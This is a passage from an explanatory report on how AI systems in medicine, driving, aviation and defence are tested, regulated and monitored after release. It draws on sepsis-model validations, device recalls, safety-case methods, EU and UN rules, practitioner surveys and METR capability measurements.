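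At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alarms were right. Alarms are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors haven't promptly given antibiotics, and the model caught 183 of these, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Epic objected to the choice of threshold. A different threshold would have traded missed cases against false alarms, but it wouldn't have changed the model's area under the curve of 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

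In 2022 Epic released a revised model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues at Michigan also studied when the original model gave its warnings. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), they found an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors were already worried, which an accuracy score that ignores timing would not show.

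Unlike incident reports, an external validation like Michigan's has labels for every patient, including those the model missed. But it covers only one hospital over one period, and results could be better or worse at a hospital with different patients or different habits of ordering tests.

Conditions can also change within the same hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the increase may have been justified, since the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The study didn't check the alerts against diagnoses, so it couldn't separate useful warnings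 from false ones.

### Recalls and drift in medical AI

Recall records cover far more products than any one hospital can test. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to have been recalled.

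The early timing of the recalls is some evidence that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed, but many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The 94% of devices that weren't recalled may also have faults, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault and the company acts on it. A model that misses more cancers each year may never be recalled if nobody notices. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had over 90% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that these companies may have rushed products out, but they may also have sold more units or monitored them more closely.

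In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's database of adverse events and judged it insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective. Its categories suit devices that break, but a gradual loss of accuracy in a new group of patients is difficult to report as an event.

Live trials can detect such changes if someone monitors the right measures. In the breast screening study by Kelly and colleagues, the rise in recall rates was visible without any confirmed diagnoses, but a hospital whose system started to miss more cancers might not know for years.

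## Rules for systems in use: what evidence regulators ask for

Tests, proofs, simulations and crash records each support a different claim about a system, and a regulator has to decide whether together they justify allowing it on the road or in a clinic. Under new rules for automated driving, regulators ask the manufacturer to justify this openly in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of medical devices and other AI products ask for much of the same evidence in other forms. Hardly any of these rules state how much evidence is enough.

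### Building a safety case

A widely used method for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine reusable patterns of argument with a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Describe the component's job, its surroundings and the safety requirement it inherits from the whole system.
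2. **Requirements.** Translate this into requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** Collect training and test data, and justify why they suit those requirements.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and record the choices made along the way.
5. **Verification.** Check the model against its requirements with fresh data or formal proof.
6. **Deployment.** Put the model into the system, test the two together and plan for the model's mistakes.

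Each stage of AMLAS adds a piece of the argument, and developers go back a stage when the evidence is too weak. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before release. So it doesn't directly fit a chatbot, or a robot that keeps learning by trial and error.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, and puts the output of the full process at 34 items of evidence. Here is a fragment for a similar detector, with invented numbers:

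| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | In the declared conditions, the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians by the time the car is 50 metres away. |
| Argument | The miss rate is below 1% by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, and these four combinations cover the declared conditions. |
| Evidence | 300 approaches in each combination, without a miss. |
| Doubt | The rain approaches took place in a simulator, which may show wet pedestrians more clearly than a real camera does. |
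| Response | Repeat the rain approaches on a test track. If the detector does worse there, remove rain from the declared conditions. |

The statistics are the strongest part of the argument, since 300 approaches without a failure are enough to support the 1% figure in each combination, by the $3/p$ rule. But the argument also assumes that the four combinations cover everything the developer declared, and testing more approaches in the same combinations can't show that. The combinations may leave out dusk, for example, or pedestrians in wheelchairs.

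Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence research agency Dstl, call an assumption like this a side claim. They often omit side claims from their outlines to save space, but say a real safety case would have to justify them. They call doubts "defeaters" and distinguish two kinds. The worry about the simulator is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to distrust the evidence without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater would be evidence against the claim itself, such as a month of recordings in which the detector missed 3% of real pedestrians in the rain.

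Other kinds of evidence support other parts of the argument. A proof could show that the brakes stop the car in time as long as the estimated position is within half a metre of the true one. A runtime monitor could switch the feature off when the lens is dirty, which would let the developer exclude dirty lenses from the claim. Even a very good proof about the brakes doesn't make up for weak tests of the detector.

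Assessors have no agreed way to add up the doubts that remain in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating overall confidence "very much a research topic". In many cases, assessors judge for themselves that the doubts they have dealt with no longer matter, so two competent assessors could read the same safety case and reach different verdicts.

#### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two industry standards give developers more guidance, although neither is itself law. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the topics a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's claims still hold in use. For the detector, one indicator might be the share of pedestrians that the car's laser sensor found but the camera missed. If that share rose above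 1%, the company's claim would probably be false, and the company would have to revise the car or the safety case.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It sets requirements for datasets, training and the argument that the component is safe, which fill part of the gap that Salay and Czarnecki found in the older ISO 26262. Under both standards, developers have to choose and defend their own target failure rates.

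### Before release

The main rules and guidance differ most in who looks at the evidence, and when:

| Rules or guidance | Evidence accepted | Who checks it | What leads to retesting or withdrawal | Method or outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, technical documents, test results | The provider, or an outside body for some systems | Substantial modification, serious incident or failure to comply | Outcome, with methods left to standards |
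| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | Performance tests, sometimes clinical data | The FDA | A significant change outside an approved plan, or a defect | Mostly outcome, but each approved plan fixes its own methods |
| UN rules, automated driving | Safety case, with simulation, track and road tests | Auditors and approval authorities | A change affecting the approval, or poor results in use | Outcome |
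| US federal rules, automated driving | The manufacturer's own certification | The road safety regulator NHTSA, mostly after sale | A safety defect, which leads to a recall | Test methods for vehicle equipment, none yet for driving skill |
| European aviation guidance | Data matched to an operational design domain, tests, monitoring | The aviation authority | A design change affecting the approval | Objectives, with suggested methods |
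| US defence guidebook | Tests, simulation, formal proofs, checks on data | Government test teams | New configurations or missions | Suggested methods |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. The provider, usually the developer, must document and test the system and declare that it complies, unless the law requires an outside assessment. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards bodies are writing standards that explain how to comply, and a provider that follows the finished standards is legally presumed to comply. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), three of these standards were in public draft in May 2026, and most of the others were still in preparation.

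Partly because of this delay, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft come mostly under their own laws. Machinery, including many robots, has also come mostly under its own law since July 2026, and the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

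#### Automated driving

The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They must also show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists further requirements, including virtual, track and real-world testing and a safety case covering the whole task of driving. The site also reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass marks.

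The requirement about simulators addresses one of the main weaknesses of simulated evidence. The "competent human" standard is harder to apply, because nobody knows the crash rate of drivers who are always sober and attentive. A manufacturer could compare its cars with a model of a good driver in chosen situations, but someone would have to justify both the model and the situations.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a robotaxi needs NHTSA's approval before it goes on the road only if it requires an exemption from a vehicle standard. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that those standards mainly assume a human driver, and that NHTSA relies on investigations and recalls to oversee automated vehicles. NHTSA has begun work on the first performance standards for automated driving and on new safety guidance. It has also withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary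 programme for reviewing automated vehicles. For now, each state decides whether to require a permit before robotaxis can operate there.

#### Aviation and defence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays particular attention to the conditions in which a network will operate. In 2021 it published its first guidance on machine learning, which covered systems that assist people, and in 2024 it extended the guidance to systems that work alongside people. The applicant specifies the permitted range and distribution of each quantity in the operational design domain (ODD), and notes how the quantities depend on one another.

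For a network that finds the runway in camera images, the ODD might include distance, approach angle, visibility and the height of the sun. The applicant has to show that the training and test data cover these conditions in suitable proportions, and the system has to detect when it has left them. If the ODD also gives the distributions of these conditions, it contains part of an operational profile and can support a forecast of the failure rate. But a condition that nobody listed can still cause failures inside the ODD, as the wing's shadow did in the taxiing experiment.

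In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into formal specifications. The European Union's July 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason is that small changes in input can alter the output. Another is that developers change the systems so quickly that old test results may not apply. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and using formal methods to supplement physical tests.

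The guidebook also advises test teams to check that each requirement has a viable test programme, not just that it is testable in principle. A requirement of at most one failure per million missions is testable in principle, but by the $3/p$ rule, showing that a system meets it would take about three million missions without a failure. Finding this out before signing a contract is much cheaper than finding out afterwards. The guidebook advises government teams on how to inform buying decisions, so it doesn't work like a licence. It leaves most of the detail on generative AI to later editions.

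### During use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release ("post-market monitoring"; artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). Providers must collect performance data throughout a system's life, check that the system still complies, and act on what they find. The data may come from the organisations using the system or from other sources.

The Act doesn't specify how many correct answers a provider must collect, or how far accuracy may fall before the provider must respond. The Commission was going to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements take effect. Spain's AI regulator has already published its own guide. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support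 Compliance* lists the guide's main elements, which include performance indicators, automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests. Of these, the accuracy tests matter most, because the other two can miss cases where the correct answers change but the inputs look the same.

Providers also have to report serious incidents. European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or the user organisation becomes aware of the incident:

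- **15 days** in general, or sooner once the provider has established a likely causal link;
- **10 days** if someone has died;
- **2 days** for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule is sensible for neural networks, because retraining a network on the case it got wrong could make the original failure impossible to reproduce. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already requires reports of injuries.

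These two articles took effect in August 2026, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the provisions defining those systems come into force on the postponed dates. The duties therefore seem to have little practical effect until December 2027. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incidents by August 2025, and published a draft that September.

Reporting rules, including the FDA's rules for adverse events, work better for sudden harm than for a gradual loss of accuracy. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but no general rule requires them to measure an AI device's accuracy continuously.

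On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources developers and hospitals rely on, what should trigger a response, and how people's use of a device affects the results. It was especially interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. The request did not propose any requirements, and its questions show that the agency still had much to decide about monitoring devices it had been authorising for years.

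The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and report on it, and vehicles must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. NHTSA instead collects reports of individual crashes. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, according to WardsAuto. An authority applying the UN rules could in principle compare failures with distance driven, but NHTSA can't do this from crash reports alone.

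### After a change

The FDA has probably gone furthest in deciding what should happen when a model changes. Since December 2022, American law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

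Suppose a company expects hospitals to buy a new type of mammography scanner. Its plan could allow it to retrain its network on images from that scanner and release the update without a new application, but only if sensitivity is at least as good as before, measured to within three percentage points.

The value of a plan like this depends on its tests. Extrapolating from Kelly and colleagues' estimate for a margin of five percentage points, measuring sensitivity to within three would take roughly 420 to 560 screen-detected cancers, all from the new scanner. The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If a hospital installs the scanner before the manufacturer changes the software, the plan doesn't require a new test.

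The AI Act has a comparable provision for systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider described it in advance and included it in the original assessment.

Older systems have a broader exemption. A system first sold before the high-risk requirements apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. The exemption can therefore cover an unchanged product that distribution shift has made unsafe. For example, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements, even if the applicants it ranks become very different from those in its training data. Systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

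Automated vehicles change much more often than most medical devices. Under UN type approval, manufacturers generally have to report changes that affect the approved vehicle to the authority, which can ask for more tests. In the United States, a company can usually update its driving software without federal approval. In August 2025, for example, Waymo released software that led some of its cars to pass stopped school buses, and NHTSA could deal with the fault only after it had appeared on the road. States can act separately, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

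### Should rules name a method or an outcome?

The case for outcome-based rules is that methods for testing neural networks change faster than regulations. ISO 26262 names specific methods, and most of its verification methods don't apply to neural networks. A rule written in 2017 around that year's network verification programs would have been out of date long before 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, emphasises that the UN rules use a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

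Fixed measures can also distort behaviour, for example when companies are under pressure to lower their disengagement counts. An outcome-based rule lets developers drop a measure once it stops being informative and use better evidence when it becomes available.

The main objection is that an outcome such as "no unreasonable risk" doesn't specify when to stop testing. When the UN forum adopted its driving rules, the accompanying guidance on evidence was still in draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives September 2026 as the submission date for a refined version to the working party. The European Union's explanation for its own postponement also supports the objection. It said companies found compliance more burdensome than expected, partly because the standards meant to provide technical solutions were late.

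NHTSA may also be unable to adopt the UN approach as it stands, because American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. This requirement favours tests that give the same result whoever carries them out, and an assessor's judgement that a safety case is convincing would be hard to turn into such a test.

Writing a safety case can also persuade its writers that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious hazards, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a source of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The counter-case would probably work best if someone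 other than the manufacturer wrote it.

Regulators could let developers choose their methods but be much more specific about the claims those methods must support. They could require a developer to state a maximum failure rate, the conditions under which it holds and the level of confidence, and to report miles driven or patients seen as well as failures. The FDA's change plans already require something similar for individual products. Robotaxi developers could not verify a target for deaths before release, but they could verify one for reported crashes.

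## Surveys of practice: how far testing lags behind industry

Rules can require a company to monitor its system, but the company still needs to know how. Researchers have reviewed published monitoring methods and asked engineers what they do. They found many methods but few that anyone had tried in industry, and they found that a sizeable share of teams monitor nothing.

### What the monitoring literature covers

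Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed academic papers and grey literature, such as preprints, company websites, blogs and the documentation of software tools. Their search of six databases returned 9,147 items. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers and following citations to find more, they had 136 studies, 100 of them formally published. They excluded language models and papers that only proposed a new way to detect shifted or unfamiliar inputs.

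The monitors in these studies mostly track accuracy, changes in the input data and unusual individual inputs. Only academic papers deal with privacy, trust or energy use, and only one study measured whether the system was still worth having, for example by counting returning users. Grey literature mentions declining accuracy about twice as often as academic papers do, while academic papers, many of which concern vehicles and robots, mention safety violations about twice as often as grey literature does.

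Nearly half of the studies describe monitoring that needs no labels, which can miss a change in the correct answers themselves.

The monitors themselves have had little testing. Just over half of the studies relied on laboratory experiments, simulations, mathematical analysis or academic case studies, and nearly a quarter offered no evaluation beyond a small example. Only 18 of the 136 studies took place in an industrial setting, and that category includes surveys of practitioners as well as trials of monitors. So at most 18 studies provide published evidence that these monitors work in practice. Companies may have tested others without publishing the results.

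The tools that the studies mention most often are Grafana, Prometheus, Evidently and MLflow. Prometheus and Grafana are general-purpose tools for recording and charting measurements such as memory use and response times. A model can respond quickly and stay within its memory limits but still make wrong predictions. Teams can chart accuracy too, but only if they have labels to calculate it from.

### What practitioners report

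A companion survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), asked 91 practitioners in 11 countries about their experience. Of these, 70% said they had run into problems with systems in use, and accuracy problems came up in 38% of the answers about what had gone wrong. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked their systems by hand because they found the tools too complicated or unsuited to their work. They had particular trouble setting alert thresholds, and complained of getting so many alerts that they grew tired of them. Such complaints are to be expected, because when failures are rare, most alarms are false.

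A third of the respondents lived in Pakistan, and two thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer. The results may therefore not apply well to a robotaxi company or a large AI developer.

Other surveys suggest that many teams don't monitor their models at all. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners in which most models in use had no monitoring. In DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, a survey for 2025–2026 by an online community of data engineers, 30% said they didn't monitor models, and 37% used Prometheus and Grafana. But 17% of respondents had no model in use to monitor. If the same people answered both questions, between 16% and 36% of respondents with a model in use didn't monitor it.

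In the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's survey *The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024), 45% of the 177 respondents named monitoring as a challenge, more than named any other. The institute cautions in its overview of the *State of Production ML reports* that the 135 respondents to the 2025 edition selected themselves, so the results describe them and not the whole field. The same is presumably true of the 2024 results. Surveys like these can show how many teams monitor their systems, but not how many failures those teams miss, because respondents can't report failures they don't know about.

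### The National Academies on cars and aircraft

The research agenda in the National Academies' 2025 report on safety-critical machine learning lists ten gaps. One is in formal verification, which the report calls "orders of magnitude behind" the best current perception models, because researchers compare their methods on small networks and small images.

The National Academies also found little in research, standards or engineering practice about evaluating whole systems during integration or in operation. Their report distinguishes learner-centric evaluation, which tests a model by itself, from application-centric evaluation, which tests the system containing it where people will use it. For a pedestrian detector, the first could mean scoring it on labelled photographs, and the second finding out whether a car with that detector stops in time on real streets.

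*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) is the reference for that finding. It reviews testing of components, integrated systems and systems after release, and finds much research on components but little on the rest, which leads practitioners to improvise. The two reports are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to two. The finding also looks somewhat dated, because Waymo's crash comparisons and OpenAI's deployment simulation both evaluate systems under conditions of actual use, and the UL 4600 standard calls for performance indicators during operation.

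The agenda also separates three qualities that a system might have:

- **Reliability** is performing well under controlled, expected conditions.
- **Robustness** is continuing to perform well when conditions are somewhat off, for example when the data have shifted slightly.
- **Resilience** is performing, or recovering, when something unexpected happens.

A self-driving car might be reliable on a dry street by day and robust to a dirty lens, yet lack the resilience to cope with an unforeseen event. In 2023, for example, the Cruise robotaxi failed to cope with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. According to the National Academies, researchers have mostly studied the reliability of individual models, have more recently started studying their robustness, and have largely neglected resilience. Accuracy on a test set can't measure resilience, because nobody can collect labelled examples of an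 event they haven't thought of. Testers can still disturb a system and see whether it recovers, as in the experiment where a backup controller steadied a pendulum after someone pushed it.

The report recommends public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure would do in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk, meaning probability times harm, below a limit for a whole range of operational profiles. Suppose a car fails on 1% of night trips and 0.1% of day trips, with equal harm. If between 20% and 60% of trips are at night, its overall failure rate would be between 0.28% and 0.64%, and the developer would have to keep the risk below the limit even at 0.64%. Developers would not need to know the exact profile, but somebody would still have to justify the range.

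An earlier report, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), examined how the US Air Force tests AI. It concluded that existing test procedures don't carry over directly to AI, and urged the Air Force to write new ones as soon as possible. At the time, the Air Force was hardly using AI. Of the 80 AI projects it had funded by April 2021, 74 were for research, development and testing. As far as the report's committee could tell, it had not bought any modern AI through its standard process for major purchases, except possibly in secret programmes. The Air Force therefore had a chance to work out its tests before it depended on the systems, unlike a city that already has robotaxis on its streets.

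The Air Force report also covers people in more detail. It describes a pilot and an aircraft that share decisions as the hardest case to test, because mismatches between what a person and a computer can do are difficult to anticipate or simulate. Something similar happened in Austin, when a Waymo car sent a remote assistant a question about a school bus and received the wrong answer.

### How large is the gap?

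#### Size of networks

The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had about 70,000 parameters, and the winning program settled 62% of their properties. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer from 2020, has 86 million parameters, over 1,000 times as many. For language models, the best partial certificates cover a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. GPT-3, also from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,400 times as many. Developers no longer publish the sizes of most of their leading models.

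These ratios are only a rough guide, because size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. According to the 2025 agenda, verifying the image classifier VGG-16 would need new, memory-efficient methods when every pixel can vary. The following year's competition didn't fully test this, because some of its VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change.

#### Time between updates

A more practical measure is whether developers can gather evidence about a system before they replace it. These estimates use figures from earlier sections:

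| Evidence | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo's injury crashes are rarer than its human benchmark | about a week |
| GPT-5.4's failure rates match the forecasts | 6½ weeks |
| A breast screening system's sensitivity, to within five points | 4 to 5½ months |
| Waymo's fatal crashes are rarer than those of human drivers | almost 2 years |

Waymo's fleet drives about 3 million miles a week. Over that distance, it would have 11 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and two at its own usual rate. A fleet as dangerous as the benchmark would have two or fewer only about 0.1% of the time, so a week of driving is enough to check an update for a large increase in injuries, though not in deaths. The screening estimate assumes that cancers are found as fast as they were at the 12 sites in the live British trial.

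For language models, evidence of whether a forecast was right arrives barely in time for the next release. OpenAI's study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every ten weeks. Checking the GPT-5.4 forecasts took about two thirds of those ten weeks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed its simulation before it had made a fair comparison.

#### Length of tasks

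METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

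To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and few remained that models couldn't do. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take more than a year to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top.

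METR has since added longer tasks, but these are expensive to prepare because skilled people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If tasks have to get longer as fast as the time horizon does, this cost will also rise about tenfold a year, unless METR uses fewer tasks or fewer people.

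Success is also harder to judge on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. New tests are needed as models improve, but for now models aren't much help in designing them.

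A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it doesn't predict rare failures, and it may not predict ordinary ones well either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The share varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

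Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do in real work. The models, tasks and scoring all differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap between 27 hours and two to four hours is large, and it is in the expected direction, since METR's tasks are self-contained and real ones often depend on other people and unfinished work.

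### Why testing is behind

The most widely supported explanation is the lack of agreed requirements. The monitoring review by Naveed and colleagues found no systematic method for specifying what a monitor should check, and reports that teams typically decide based on past incidents, intuition, or trial and error. Their survey paper cites ten interviews about safety-critical systems, which found that it was unclear which checks to run and that safety standards gave too little technical guidance. Legal rules also seldom state how much evidence is enough. Without a requirement, testers can't tell whether a method is good enough, and companies can't tell when they have finished testing.

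Private data is the best-supported explanation for why testing of language models lags behind industry. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them against that evidence. METR also depended on the developer when it evaluated GPT-5 a year earlier. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Outside researchers who replayed public conversations made noticeably less accurate forecasts than OpenAI did with its own recent conversations.

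There is less direct evidence for commercial pressure. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers", so competition accounts for some of the secrecy. It is harder to show that competition makes companies release systems before testing them properly. Frequent releases could be a sign of this, but rapid technical progress would also produce them. The high share of medical AI recalls among publicly traded companies is similarly ambiguous.

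The National Academies and the monitoring review both found that academic research concentrates on small benchmarks. This is partly a result of testing's lag behind industry. Researchers verify small networks because their programs can't handle large ones, and publishing a larger network wouldn't change that. Better datasets would probably help more with monitoring, since many researchers have no access to a real system and its failures. Naveed and colleagues suggest that companies share data from real failures, or synthetic versions where the real data are confidential.

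### Learning from staged release

Some engineers would call it unfair to compare pre-release tests with the released systems, because they never expected those tests to be sufficient. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) is based on interviews with 18 engineers who worked on chatbots, self-driving cars, financial systems and other applications. These engineers evaluated a model throughout a staged release, then kept monitoring it and responding to problems.

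Releasing a new version in stages limits how many failures users experience before the developer can detect a problem. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and a new version fails badly in one out of 10,000. Releasing it to everyone causes about 1,000 failures on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of users causes about 10. Under the $3/p$ rule, ruling out a failure rate that high takes 30,000 conversations without a failure, which the 1% stage supplies in about seven hours. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take 300 days at the same stage. Staged release therefore works well for fairly common failures, provided that someone recognises them when they happen.

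Waymo's monitoring found the first known case of its cars illegally passing a stopped school bus within five weeks of the faulty software release, and every affected car had new software eight weeks later. No collisions had occurred, so monitoring helped. But a Waymo car passed another stopped school bus after the fix, and federal regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes again after an earlier remedy. Quick repair narrows the gap only if the repair works, and establishing that takes more testing.

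The argument is weaker for medicine, where a missed cancer may stay hidden for years, and for the many companies that don't monitor their models. The 18 engineers show what teams that do this work well can achieve, but the larger surveys, despite their flawed samples, are better evidence of how common such work is.

Companies as well as universities have developed these methods. OpenAI developed deployment simulation, and Waymo's researchers built the crash benchmarks for their own cars. The monitoring review includes systems that engineers at Amazon and LinkedIn described. Companies have an advantage when a method needs real users. Formal verification needs only a network and a property to check, and it has advanced largely through an open competition. Outside researchers can check a proof or enter a better program, but they can't rerun OpenAI's forecasts on the private conversations it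 used.
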